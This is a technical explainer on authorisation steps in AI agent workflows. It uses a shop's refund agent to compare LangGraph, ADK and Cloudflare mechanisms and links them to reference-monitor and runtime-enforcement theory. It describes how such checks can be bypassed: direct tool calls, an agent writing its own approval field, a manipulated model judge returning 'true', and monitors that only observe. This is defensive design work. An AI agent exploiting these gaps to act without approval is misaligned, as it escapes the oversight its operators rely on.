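# Authorisation nodes in graph-structured AI agent workflows

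## Decision, authorisation and execution as separate steps

An authorisation node is a step in an AI agent's workflow used only to allow an action the agent has proposed, deny it, or refer it to a person. It comes after the step that proposes the action and before the step that carries it out. Developers add these nodes because agents now take actions with outside effects, such as paying refunds, sending messages and changing records. A language model's own judgement about whether it may take such actions is hard to predict and harder to check afterwards.

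### Loops and graphs

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools to carry them out. The model only produces text. To get a refund paid, it produces a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a named function with given arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount. The program around the model reads the request, and authorisation then determines whether the program runs the function.

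The simplest agent is a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, runs any tool call the model returns, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model returns no more tool calls or the program reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems of this kind, where the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for systems that run models and tools along code paths a developer has laid down. Many systems combine the two, with the model choosing what to propose and the developer fixing what happens next.

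A workflow graph specifies which steps can follow which. LangChain's *Graph API* defines the three parts of a graph in LangGraph, the company's open-source framework. The state is a shared record that every step can read and update. Nodes are the steps, written as functions that read the state, do some work and return changes to it. Edges are the permitted moves between nodes. A normal edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge calls a routing function, which reads the state during the run and returns the name of the next node.

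Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, represents a workflow as a graph G = (N, E, S), where N is the nodes, E the edges and S the state. Each node is a function from state to state, and a routing function r: S → N takes a state and returns a node. Because the state is the only input to r, whatever the route depends on has to be in the state, where somebody can inspect it. However, a routing function can itself call a language model, as in Roitman's example of a supervisor that assigns work to other agents. The graph then fixes the list of destinations, but the model still picks among them.

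A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state from which a paused or failed run can resume. LangGraph can save one after every step and store them all under one identifier for the run. According to LangChain, a graph of two nodes in a row produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. Human approval depends on checkpoints because the reviewer must be able to see the state and the run must be able to resume after the reviewer answers, which may be days later.

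A graph that moves from node to node by rule is a state machine. The developer lists in advance which steps can follow which, and the run cannot leave that list, whereas in a free-running loop the model can take any step its tools make possible at any moment. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fixed graph as declaring the permitted transitions before execution, and conditional routing as selecting among them with information from the current run. *GraphFlow* (2026), an architecture for visual workflows, goes further than most. Its agent can write, edit and launch a diagram, but a separate runtime executes it and calls the agent to choose the next step only if the diagram contains an explicit node for that.

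### Where the graph form comes from

State machines date from the 1950s, and engineers have long used them in systems such as traffic lights. Business software adopted a similar idea in workflow engines, which move a purchase order or an expense claim through fixed steps, including a sign-off. Temporal, a modern workflow engine, keeps long processes running through crashes and retries. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that such engines can also wrap steps that call a language model.

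Early language-model agents mostly did not separate these steps. ReAct, a method from 2022, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting under a single prompt. In 2023, AutoGPT ran that kind of loop unattended, and Roitman lists runaway execution, high cost and unreliable output among the results.

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) returns to the state machine. It criticises the practice of writing a whole procedure into one prompt and leaving the model to work out how far it has got. It argues that expecting the model always to judge its progress correctly is unrealistic, and that keeping track of those judgements is almost impossible. For a set of database questions, it splits the work into six states: start, observe the tables, solve, verify, handle an error, and end. A transition function δ: S × Γ* → S takes the current state and the message history, Γ*, and returns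 the next state. The function can use a plain text match, such as checking the output for the word "Error", or put a separate question to a model.

*StateFlow*, by Wu and colleagues, and LangGraph use the word "state" differently. A state in *StateFlow* is roughly a node in LangGraph, while LangGraph's state serves the same purpose as *StateFlow*'s message history. Roitman dates "graph engineering" as a discipline to 2026, but the practice is older than the label, since *StateFlow* had conditional transitions and error routes two years earlier.

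### Authentication, authorisation and approval

*StateFlow* is about getting answers right, but permission needs further distinctions that ordinary speech tends to blur. Authentication establishes who is asking. Authorisation determines whether that caller may take this action now. Approval is a person's decision about one particular action.

*AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), a design for governing deployed agents, keeps decision, authorisation and execution separate. At the point of execution, it checks the authenticated caller and the requested tool and action. Where policy requires approval, a person decides on that action's scope. This approval is only one input to authorisation. It makes the action eligible to proceed, but the action must still pass checks on the current task, scope and ownership. These checks are sensible because circumstances can change after approval. For example, after a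 manager approves a refund, someone else may refund the order before the payment is made.

Identity is also less useful for deciding what an agent may do than for deciding what a person may do. Roitman gives the example of an agent that should only read files while researching, but needs to write them when its task is to fix and commit code. The agent and its credentials are the same in both cases, but the correct authorisation decision differs. He concludes that authorisation has to happen at each call.

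A component that decides is also different from a component that enforces. Roitman describes an agent gateway, a layer between agents and the tools they call. Inside it, a policy engine evaluates rules, for instance that a research agent may search the web but may not send email unless its task is flagged for approved communication. The engine only returns a decision, and the gateway forwards the call or holds it back. If the agent can reach the mail server another way, the email can still go out even though the engine correctly returned "deny". Roitman concedes that a gateway can enforce policy only on the calls it can observe, which exclude actions inside sandboxed code. *AZOWL AgentOps* reports a similar split among its own checks. Some hold a command before it runs, while a monitor on the agent's command shell can flag activity only after it has happened, so it may help an auditor but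 cannot block anything.

*Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, models the decision as a state machine. An action goes from proposed to evaluating, and then to permitted, deferred or denied. A deferred action cannot move directly to permitted. When the awaited signal arrives, such as a person's approval, the action returns to evaluating, and the system judges it again under the policy and state at that time. If anything prevents the system from producing a valid decision record, the action counts as denied.

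### A refund from request to record

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that can propose refunds. Under the shop's policy, refunds of up to 100 euros go through automatically, refunds above 100 and up to 1,000 euros need a person's approval, and the agent may not pay anything larger. The workflow has six nodes.

| Node | What happens there | What it writes to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The model reads the message and the order and produces a refund tool call, which the program stores without running | Order, amount, reason |
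| Authorise | Ordinary code compares the proposal with the policy and with any approval | Verdict, policy version |
| Await approval | The run pauses and a member of staff sees the proposal | Approval: who, when, yes or no, for which order and amount |
| Execute | The program sends the payment instruction | Result |
| Refuse | The program tells the customer that the refund will not go ahead | Result |
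| Record | The program writes the audit record | Record number |

Two more fields, the customer's request and the customer's identity, are in the state from the start. The nodes have nine edges between them.

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Propose | Always |
| Propose | Authorise | Always |
| Authorise | Execute | The verdict is "allow" |
| Authorise | Await approval | The verdict is "ask a person" |
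| Authorise | Refuse | The verdict is "deny" |
| Await approval | Authorise | The reviewer has answered |
| Execute | Record | Always |
| Refuse | Record | Always |
| Record | End | Always |

The only edge into execute comes from authorise, so every path to a payment passes the check, a property called gate coverage. The edge out of await approval leads back to authorise, as in *Faramesh*. This creates a cycle, and Roitman warns that a cycle without a termination guard can run forever. The rule that authorise applies provides this guard. It returns "allow" for amounts up to 100 euros, and for amounts up to 1,000 euros if the state holds a yes for exactly this order and amount. It returns "ask a person" for amounts between those limits only if the approval field is still empty, so it cannot ask again once a reviewer has answered. In every other case, including a missing or unreadable amount,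 it returns "deny".

A customer writes that her 420-euro coffee machine arrived broken. The shop's login has already authenticated her, so the state initially contains her message and her customer number. In the propose node, the model finds order 7731 and produces a tool call for a refund of 420 euros, with the reason "arrived damaged". The program stores the call without running it.

The authorise node compares 420 with the limits, finds no approval and writes "ask a person" along with the version of the policy it applied. The routing function reads that verdict and returns "await approval". The run stops there with its state saved in a checkpoint, so nothing needs to keep running overnight.

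The next morning a staff member opens the case, sees the order, the amount and the reason, and approves the refund. The program writes the approval into the state and resumes the run. Authorise runs again, matches the approval against the proposal and returns "allow". Execute sends the payment and stores the payment reference. Record saves what the model proposed, both verdicts and the policy version used for each, who approved the refund and when, and what the payment system returned.

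This run would leave eight checkpoints by LangChain's way of counting: the empty one, the one with the request, and one for each of the six node runs. In LangGraph, a new value replaces the old one by default, so the verdict field has to be a list that keeps earlier verdicts. Otherwise, the final state will hold "allow" with no trace of the earlier "ask a person".

If the reviewer had said no, `authorise` would have returned "deny" and the run would have gone to `refuse` and then to `record`. Pearson and colleagues publish code for a policy-review assistant that works differently. It pauses high-risk answers for a reviewer, but the edges after the pause are unconditional, so the run always goes to a node that applies the feedback and then to one that finalises the decision. A rejection follows the same route as an approval and is a value in the state that later code has to read. This can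 be enough for a draft that staff will read, but a rejection should have its own edge when the next node pays out money.

### The same rule in a prompt

If the shop had instead put its refund limits in the model's instructions, the model would probably have followed them most of the time, but the only sign of a check would have been whatever the model wrote about it. The model would also have processed the limits alongside the customer's message. Pearson and colleagues call conditions placed in instructions this way "hidden prompt logic", and want them turned into named routes that a developer can test, trace and change.

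The difference is clearest in testing. A developer can build a state with an amount of 420 and an empty approval field, run authorise on it, and fail the build unless the verdict is "ask a person". The test needs no language model and gives the same result each time. A tester can check a sentence in a prompt only by running the model many times with many customer messages and counting how often it complies. With the graph, a reviewer can also read the nine edges, and an auditor can read an entry for each pass through the check.

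*StateFlow* comes close to measuring the effect of prompting against that of structure, though for a different purpose. Wu and colleagues tested a better order of steps for the database questions in two ways, by writing it into a ReAct prompt and by enforcing it with a state machine. With GPT-3.5, the original prompt solved 50.7% of the tasks, the rewritten prompt 57.7% and the state machine 63.7%. With GPT-4, the rewritten prompt seems to have hurt performance, solving 57.9% against the original's 60.2%, while the state machine solved 69.3%.

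The experiment used old models and measured correct answers, and it included no rules about permission. The state machine also gave the model shorter instructions at each step, which may account for part of the gain. When the researchers removed one state at a time with GPT-3.5, the verify state, in which the model checked its own answer, mattered least. Removing it lowered the share of correct answers by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the state that looked up the tables.

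A firm check doesn't require a graph. In a plain loop, a developer can check the amount inside the refund function, which will then reject a 420-euro refund whatever the model writes. The graph adds a pause that can outlast the session, a separate path for refusals and a history of the route taken. Pearson and colleagues advise against LangGraph for workflows with no branches and no state to preserve. When approval happens outside the program and the run never resumes, they suggest an ordinary queue or ticket system. Anthropic says that frameworks often hide the underlying prompts and responses, which makes faults harder to find.

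A node's name also does not guarantee what is inside it. The shop could build the authorise node as a call to a language model, with the refund policy in its prompt. The diagram would look the same, but the 420-euro test might no longer give the same result every time.

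## How the frameworks build an authorisation step

LangGraph treats an authorisation node like any other node. Whether it can stop a refund depends on the edges around it and on how the framework pauses and resumes a run. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and Cloudflare's agent tools can attach the check elsewhere, which changes what a reviewer can see and which calls the check covers. As of October 2026, the official documentation covers LangGraph up to version 1.2.12 and ADK up to version 2.0.0.

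### Routes in LangGraph

A developer writes the nodes and edges and then compiles the graph. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, compiling checks the graph's structure for problems such as orphaned nodes and attaches the checkpointer, which saves checkpoints. The graph then runs in "super-steps". Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, and nodes that run in sequence each have their own. LangGraph saves checkpoints between super-steps and never in the middle of a node.

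The shop can route a refund from the authorise node in two ways. With a conditional edge, the node writes its verdict to the state, and a separate routing function reads it and chooses the next node. With `Command`, an object that a node can return, the authorise node updates the state and chooses the next node itself. LangChain prefers conditional edges when a step only needs to route. They also suit authorisation better, because the verdict has to be in the state before anything can act on it. A node that returns a `Command` can send the run to the execute node without recording a verdict.

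`Command` also adds a route without removing the existing ones. Suppose await approval returns a `Command` that leads to refuse, but the developer has left a normal edge from await approval to execute, wrongly assuming that the `Command` would override it. LangGraph will follow both routes, and the shop will pay a refund that the reviewer rejected. LangChain's safeguard is to give each node either fixed edges or routing at run time, never both.

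The diagram of the graph may also fail to show the real routes. LangChain's *add_conditional_edges* warns that the developer has to list the possible destinations, either in a type hint on the routing function or in an explicit map. Otherwise, the diagram shows lines from authorise to every node in the workflow, and a reviewer cannot pick out the three real routes. For `Command`, LangGraph draws the edges listed in a type hint on the node. Python does not enforce type hints, so the diagram shows only what the developer declared, and a reviewer still has to read the code to check it.

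In LangGraph, any node can write to any field of the state, including fields outside its declared input. If the propose node copied all of the model's output into the state, the model could fill in the approval field itself. The propose node should therefore write only the order, the amount and the reason.

### Pausing and resuming a refund

To wait overnight for a reviewer, the shop needs a checkpointer that writes to durable storage such as a database, an identifier for the run (LangGraph's "thread ID"), and a call to a function called `interrupt`. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes the sequence:

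1. The node calls `interrupt` with the information that the reviewer should see.
2. The call raises an exception, which is the usual way for Python code to break off. LangGraph catches it, saves the state and waits indefinitely.
3. The reviewer answers, and the shop's application calls the graph again with the same thread ID and the answer.
4. LangGraph loads the saved state and runs the paused node again from its first line. This time, `interrupt` returns the answer instead of pausing.

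In shortened form, the refund workflow looks like this:

```
propose(state):
    call = model(state.message, tools = [refund])
    return order, amount and reason from call

authorise(state):
    if amount is missing, unreadable or not above 0:      verdict = "deny"
    else if amount <= 100:                                verdict = "allow"
    else if amount > 1000:                                verdict = "deny"
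    else if approval is empty:                            verdict = "ask a person"
    else if approval is a yes for this order and amount:  verdict = "allow"
    else:                                                 verdict = "deny"
    add (verdict, policy version) to the list of verdicts

route(state) -> execute | await_approval | refuse:
    "allow"         -> execute
    "ask a person"  -> await_approval
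    anything else   -> refuse

await_approval(state):
    answer = interrupt(order, amount, reason), reply must fit the form Decision
    return approval = (answer, reviewer, time, order, amount)

execute(state):
    return result = pay(order, amount, key = thread ID + order)

edges:
    START -> propose -> authorise -> (route)
    await_approval -> authorise
    execute -> record,  refuse -> record,  record -> END
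```

The await approval node does so little because it restarts in step 4. Code above the `interrupt` call runs once before the pause and again after it. If the node emailed the reviewer before the call, the reviewer would get two emails. If it sent the payment before the call, the customer would have the money before anyone had answered, and might get it twice. LangChain's rule is that code before an `interrupt` should be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, and that actions with outside effects should come after the pause or in a separate node. LangGraph does not repeat finished nodes when a run resumes.

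A separate execute node can still pay twice, because a retry will send the payment again if the node fails after paying but before finishing. The pseudocode therefore passes a key with each payment so that the payment system can detect a repeat. LangGraph also offers "tasks", functions whose stored results it reuses when a node restarts.

LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock and policy after a long pause. The edge from await approval back to authorise partly does this, because authorise applies the current policy. However, the pseudocode compares the policy only with the state. Authorise would also have to look the order up again to detect that a colleague has already refunded it.

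A workflow can also misread the reviewer's answer. LangChain's basic approval example treats any non-empty text as approval, even the word "no", because it only checks whether the answer counts as true in Python. Version 1.2.12 of LangGraph lets the developer attach a typed form to the `interrupt` call, and LangGraph then converts the reply to that form or rejects it. If the form is written in JSON Schema, it only describes the expected reply, and LangGraph does not check the reply against it.

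Other faults come from how `interrupt` works inside a node. It pauses the run by raising an exception, so a broad error handler around the call will catch the exception and prevent the pause. LangGraph matches answers to questions only by their order when a node calls `interrupt` twice. If the code skips the first question after the restart, the reviewer's answer to it will go to the second. Using one `interrupt` per node avoids this. When several refunds pause in parallel, each pause has its own ID, and the application can return the answers together, each labelled with the ID of its pause.

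A paused run resumes under the developer's latest compiled graph. If someone replaces the edge from *await approval* to *authorise* with one to *execute*, every refund waiting at that moment will go to *execute*, even if the reviewer answers "no". An audit record should therefore include both the graph version and the policy version. Other changes do less harm. Removing or renaming the node that a run is about to enter makes the run fail. Renaming a state field loses its saved value, so *authorise* will return "deny" if that field is the amount.

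The JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Graph API overview* describes "untracked" values, which LangGraph leaves out of checkpoints and resets when the run resumes. They suit a database connection, but not an amount that the workflow still needs after pausing for authorisation.

LangGraph can also pause before or after a chosen node without calling `interrupt`. LangChain recommends these breakpoints only for debugging, and the developer resumes from one with an empty input, so `authorise` has no decision to read. LangGraph's default limit on super-steps has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4, which is too high to help much against repeated questions, so the shop still needs the rule of asking a reviewer only once.

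If a company already has a separate approval system, LangChain recommends reading the decision from that system and treating the resume value only as a sign that the operator has come back. A changed request needs a new submission in that system.

### Where ADK and Cloudflare attach the check

ADK, Google's framework for building agents, has two mechanisms. One, called "tool confirmation", attaches to a tool. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* lists it as experimental and introduced in version 1.14.0 of ADK for Python. The developer wraps the refund function and sets a flag, and ADK then asks for a yes or no before each call. Agno, another agent framework, has a similar flag, which Agno's *User Confirmation* recommends for sensitive operations.

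Instead of setting the flag, an ADK developer can supply a function that decides whether a call needs confirmation. In Google's example, also about paying money back, the function returns true for amounts above 1,000. Such a function can only decide whether to ask for confirmation, so the shop's ban on refunds above 1,000 euros would need further code inside the refund function.

While the tool waits, ADK gives the confirmation request an ID, and the reply must include the same ID. The reply can come from the chat window or from another program, such as one that handles email. Google notes that the feature does not work with two of ADK's session stores, including the one that uses a database. This probably makes the feature a poor fit for an approval that may take until the next day.

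Google's TypeScript version of the repayment tool checks only that somebody confirmed a payment, not who did. For amounts above 1,000, the prompt mentions manager approval, and after a confirmation the tool reports that a manager approved the payment. As written, the tool requests confirmation again if the answer is "no", while the Java version returns a rejection. Google's time-off example handles the reply more carefully. A manager can enter a number of days, and the tool grants that number or the number requested, whichever is smaller.

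ADK 2.0 has a graph engine with nodes for getting input from a person. According to Google's *Human input for agent workflows*, these nodes need no model. By default, the paused node does not run again, and the reply goes straight to the next node. Developers therefore don't have to plan for code running again, as they do in LangGraph. However, the next node receives every reply, including a "no", so the developer needs a routing step before any node that makes a payment. A setting makes the paused node run again instead, as in LangGraph.

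Google's *Announcing ADK Go 2.0* gives the example of a node that asks a person to approve a 200-dollar refund, using the fixed ID "approve_refund" for the request. The package reference on pkg.go.dev advises against reusing a fixed ID within a session, because some clients track answered requests by ID and will not show the same one again. A second refund in the same conversation could then wait for an approval that nobody has been asked to give.

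In an ADK graph, the developer lists the edges, and Google's *Build graph routes for agent workflows* shows a router with a named destination for each of its outputs. ADK also has dynamic workflows, in which one node runs other nodes from ordinary code. Google's example runs two nodes this way but lists only the edge from the start to the outer node. A check inside such a workflow may therefore work but be missing from the declared graph.

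In Cloudflare Workflows, a workflow is a program rather than a declared graph in this sense. The approval step in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* is a line that calls `waitForApproval`. The wait can last for months without keeping an agent running, and the application ends it by calling a method to approve or reject the workflow. In the sample code, the caller of the approve method also supplies the approver's name, so the name is only as reliable as the login that protects the method. Cloudflare has a separate mechanism for approving individual calls in code that a model has written.

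The workflow also needs to handle cases where nobody responds. Cloudflare's example for timeouts takes an empty result to mean that nobody answered in time, and stops with an error. The guide's basic example, an expense claim, also waits for up to seven days, but then processes the claim without checking the result. If an expired wait returns an empty result, the basic example will process a claim that nobody approved. Checking for an explicit approval before the payment would prevent this.

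| Mechanism | Where the check attaches | What is saved during a pause | How the decision returns | Are all routes in the declared graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, `interrupt` in a node | A node in the graph | The state, under the thread ID | As a resume value, and the node restarts | Yes, if the developer declares every destination |
| LangGraph, `interrupt` in a tool | Inside the tool function | The state, under the thread ID | As a resume value, and the node that runs the tool restarts | No, the tool's code handles yes and no |
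| ADK tool confirmation | A flag or function on the tool | The pending request, in the session | As a reply with the request's ID | No |
| ADK human-input node | A node in the graph | The state of the run, in the session | As a reply with the request's ID, which goes to the next node by default | Yes, except in dynamic workflows |
| Cloudflare Workflows | A line in the workflow's code | The workflow's progress | Through a call to approve or reject the workflow | There is no declared graph |

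### Four ways to reach a verdict

All these mechanisms let the developer choose how the check works. It can apply a fixed rule, call an external policy engine, wait for a person to decide or use a language model as a judge.

The shop's limits of 100 and 1,000 euros are a fixed rule, which is easy to test but covers only the cases its author thought of. If a customer claims ten refunds of 90 euros, each one is under the 100-euro limit, so the rule can catch the pattern only if the state also holds a running total. A fixed rule also cannot be used to judge whether a photograph shows a broken coffee machine.

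An external policy engine keeps the rules in a separate service, so several workflows can share them and an administrator can change them without editing a graph. One example is SpiceDB, a permissions database from AuthZed. AuthZed's *Building Agentic RAG with SpiceDB, LangChain & Weaviate* builds a LangGraph workflow that answers questions from company documents. One node retrieves documents, an authorisation node checks them against SpiceDB, and a third node has a model write the answer.

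The authorisation node sends SpiceDB a single request with the user's identity and the list of retrieved documents. It keeps a document only if SpiceDB explicitly permits it, so an unspecified result counts as a denial. If the request fails, the node treats every document as denied and passes on an empty list. In AuthZed's example, Bob from sales asks about software architecture. The search finds three engineering documents, SpiceDB permits the one that sales may also see, and the model answers using that document. The check takes about 0.04 of the total 3.4 seconds.

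AuthZed gives good reasons for a separate node, mainly that no model takes part in the decision and that the graph shows where it happens. Its claim that nothing can bypass the node is too strong, because the state still contains all the retrieved documents alongside the permitted ones. The protection therefore also depends on the answering node reading the right list. The node controls what a model may read, which is an easier problem than controlling a payment.

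For refunds, the equivalent would be to return "deny" whenever the policy engine does not respond. That protects the shop's money, but the shop refuses every refund during an outage. AuthZed's design also records an outage and a real denial the same way in the state. A separate error field would let the shop tell customers to try again later.

A person can weigh evidence that no rule anticipates, but is slow and sees only what the developer displays. In an example from Auth0, a company that sells login and permission services, an agent shops online and the user approves each purchase by phone. The purchasing tool takes a product, a quantity and an optional price limit, but the message to the user leaves out the price limit. The user may therefore approve a purchase without knowing how much the agent can spend.

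A model can also evaluate unforeseen cases, and it does so in seconds. Google's *Why we built ADK 2.0* describes a refund workflow in which a model compares a complaint with the refund policy and must output exactly "true" or "false". A routing function sends "true" to the node that issues the refund and "false" to the node that closes the ticket. Google argues that this structure limits the damage if a customer manipulates the model, because the graph has no path to an unauthorised action.

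This argument works for actions that are not in the graph, such as deleting an account, but not for the refund. The graph has a path to the refund, and the model's answer decides whether the run takes it. Anyone who misleads the model into answering "true" gets the refund. The routing function also accepts "true" anywhere in the answer, so "untrue" would count as a yes. An exact comparison would fix the matching, but the model could still be wrong. It would be safer to let the model make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. In the shop's case, it could change "allow" to "ask a person", but not the other way round.

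### A node in the graph or a check on the tool

Developers disagree about whether the check should be a node. In a LangChain forum thread, *Governance/policy checkpoint node pattern for LangGraph agents*, the developer of the policy tool TealTiger argues for a node between deciding and acting. Such a node is visible in the graph, its decisions go into the checkpoints, and a developer can add it to other graphs. It can also use information from the run. One of the example policies limits the cost of a session to five dollars, which requires a running total.

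A reply in the thread promotes Talon, a gateway that sits between LangGraph and the model provider. It can remove forbidden tools, such as those that delete records, from the list that the model receives. This requires no change to the graph's structure, but Talon's representative concedes that the gateway has no access to the graph's state unless the graph passes it on. Both posters recommend combining the two approaches. That is reasonable, although each has a product to promote and neither offers measurements.

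The main argument for putting the check on the tool is that it applies to every call to that tool, while an edge protects only the graph it belongs to. If a second agent or a nightly script also calls the shop's refund function, the authorise node in the first graph has no effect on those calls. LangChain recommends an `interrupt` inside the tool when a developer wants the same approval step in different parts of a graph.

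How much such a check covers depends on where it is placed. ADK's tool confirmation and Auth0's approval step both wrap a tool and give the agent the wrapped version. The unwrapped tool is still in the code, and another agent that receives it can run it without the check. A check inside the function itself applies wherever the function runs, although `interrupt` works only within a LangGraph run. Auth0 also keeps the access token for the shop's service away from the agent and gives it to the tool only after the user approves, which is called credential confinement. Auth0's sample tool sends its request even without a token, so the service has to reject such requests.

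A check on the tool also hides part of the process, because the graph shows a single tool node with no separate route for refusals. In LangChain's email example, the reviewer can change the recipient, subject and text, and the tool uses the new version immediately. If a reviewer changed a refund from 420 to 4,200 euros in the same way, nothing would compare the new amount with the policy. In the shop's graph, the run returns to the authorise node after the reviewer answers, and an approval for a different amount leads to "deny".

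The shop would do best to use both. The graph should handle the pause, the reviewer's answer and the route for refusals, because these depend on the state of the run. The refund function should independently reject any refund above 1,000 euros, and any refund above 100 euros without a stored approval for that order and amount. Both should read the limits from the same place, so that a change to a limit applies to both.

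## What enforcement theory says a permission check can guarantee

The advice to check a refund both in the graph and in the refund function follows from principles that computer security researchers had worked out by the mid-1970s. Researchers later studied what a program can guarantee by watching another program and intervening. They found that a good check can stop a payment that a reviewer has rejected, but can't by itself ensure that an approved payment is made.

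### The reference monitor

In 1972, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered the threat from a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write programs to reach other people's data. His report proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a program, a file or a device with a list of what that user may do. Whatever implements the monitor has to meet three requirements:

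- The system must always invoke it.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson counts any programs that can skip the check as part of the security mechanism, so they must be tamperproof and verifiable too. The check must be small enough to analyse completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

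He applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that restriction while the operating system did work on the program's behalf, so the check did not always run. The operating system could not be treated as part of the check either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

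In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call the first requirement complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery from a failure and maintenance. They also distrust systems that save the result of an earlier check to gain speed, because the user's authority may have changed since.

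They argue for small mechanisms because ordinary users don't look for a path around a check, so ordinary use does not reveal one. The shop could pay thousands of refunds correctly without learning whether such a path exists.

### The refund graph against the three requirements

The refund graph's gate coverage meets the first requirement within a single run, but no arrangement of edges can make a script pass through the gate if it calls the refund function directly.

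Crash recovery opens a less obvious gap. Suppose the server crashes after authorise has returned "allow" but before execute starts. LangGraph does not repeat finished nodes, so the run resumes at execute with the old verdict. If a manager lowered the refund limit while the server was down, the payment still goes out under the old limit. Saltzer and Schroeder warn about this kind of saved result. Checking permission inside the refund function, at the moment of payment, closes both gaps.

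The graph is weakest against tampering. The edges do not stop other nodes from writing to the approval field, and other software may be able to edit the database that holds the checkpoints. If the agent has a tool that runs code on the same machine, it may be able to reach the payment key. Moving the check, the approvals and the key into a separate service that the agent cannot alter guards against this.

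The authorise node has only about ten lines, so a reviewer can verify it in an afternoon. But the routing function, the checkpointer and LangGraph itself carry out its verdict, and a fault in any of them could send a run to execute without an "allow". By Anderson's reasoning, all three belong to the security mechanism, and the shop is unlikely to verify all of LangGraph. If a small payment service repeats the check, the shop has to trust much less code. If authorise is a language model, it fails the verification requirement, because nobody can test it on every message a customer might write.

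Even a mechanism that meets all three requirements depends on things outside it. Anderson assumes that the system has correctly identified its users and that the hardware works. If someone approves a refund from a manager's unlocked laptop, every check will accept the approval.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. It shows that such monitors can enforce only policies that meet three conditions. Here σ is a run, meaning a sequence of steps, and p(σ) means that σ obeys the policy.

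1. The policy judges each run separately. A set of runs obeys it exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in the set.
2. A violation is permanent. If p(τ) is false for a partial run τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. A violation shows in finite time. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. "Never refund more than 1,000 euros" is one, because a specific payment violates it and no later step can undo the violation.

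The first condition excludes some rules a shop might want, such as one requiring identical decisions for customers with identical claims. A monitor cannot check this rule from one refund, because compliance depends on what the agent did, or would have done, in another run. The ten refunds of 90 euros are an easier case, because the shop can treat everything the agent does in a month as one run.

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. An automaton has a set of states Q, some initial states, a set of input symbols I that represent the program's steps, and a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q. The function takes a state and a step and returns the set of possible next states. If that set is empty, the monitor stops the program before it takes the step. An automaton for refunds could look like this:

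| Current state | Step the program is about to take | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Authorise returns "allow" for order o and amount a | Cleared for o and a |
| Waiting | Any payment | None, so the monitor stops the run |
| Cleared for o and a | Payment of a for order o | Waiting |
| Cleared for o and a | Any other payment | None, so the monitor stops the run |
| Cleared for o and a | Authorise returns "deny" or "ask a person" | Waiting |

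All other steps leave the state unchanged. Because a payment returns the automaton to "waiting", a second payment needs a second verdict. This prevents the shop from paying twice, but it also blocks a legitimate retry if the first attempt failed before it reached the bank.

The automaton also depends on what the designer counts as a payment. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and he points out that the designer has to identify every way of sending a message. If the shop's agent can also issue gift vouchers, the automaton will let a 420-euro voucher through unless the designer has counted vouchers as payments.

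When monitors for several safety properties run together, they enforce all of them, so the shop can add a check to the refund function without weakening the one in the graph. Stopping more runs than necessary also never violates a safety property. A monitor that blocked every payment would enforce the refund limits, even though no customer would receive a refund.

### Why approvals are harder to enforce than refusals

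In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service, and the policy forbids the seller to do anything except provide it. A monitor can stop the seller from doing something else, but not from doing nothing, because the seller might still provide the service later, so no finite period of inaction establishes a violation.

"Every approved refund is eventually paid" is a liveness property. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines a liveness property as one that any finite run can be extended to satisfy.

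Adding a deadline changes the classification but does not solve the problem. If the shop has to pay within 24 hours, the violation shows when the time runs out, which makes the rule a safety property. Yet as Schneider notes, a monitor can stop a program but not the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can control from actions that it can only observe, and give two examples:

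- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins.
- After a request, delivery must follow within three units of time. A monitor cannot enforce this. It has to let the first three clock ticks pass, because delivery may still come, and it has no way of preventing the fourth.

If the deadline is a number of program steps instead of hours, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the last step, but the customer still has no refund.

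A workflow can enforce a refusal only while it still controls the action. Suppose the shop sends its payments to the bank at noon and the bank processes them at midnight. If a reviewer withdraws an approval at three o'clock and the shop cannot recall the payment, the workflow can only record the withdrawal. The final check should therefore come just before the shop loses control of the payment.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor able to suppress and insert actions, which they call an edit automaton, can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) treats suppression and insertion separately. Suppression lets a monitor drop a forbidden action without ending the program, and insertion lets it carry out actions the program has not taken.

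The refund workflow does something similar when it stores the model's tool call and pays later, so an approved refund doesn't depend on the model making the call again. The execute node, the saved state and the retries make this possible, and the authorise node contributes only the verdict. The payment can still fail if the bank rejects it.

### Refusal safety and authorisation completeness

A workflow with human approval therefore needs two separate guarantees. Refusal safety means that a denied action has no effect after the denial. Authorisation completeness means that every action still permitted and feasible is completed within a set limit.

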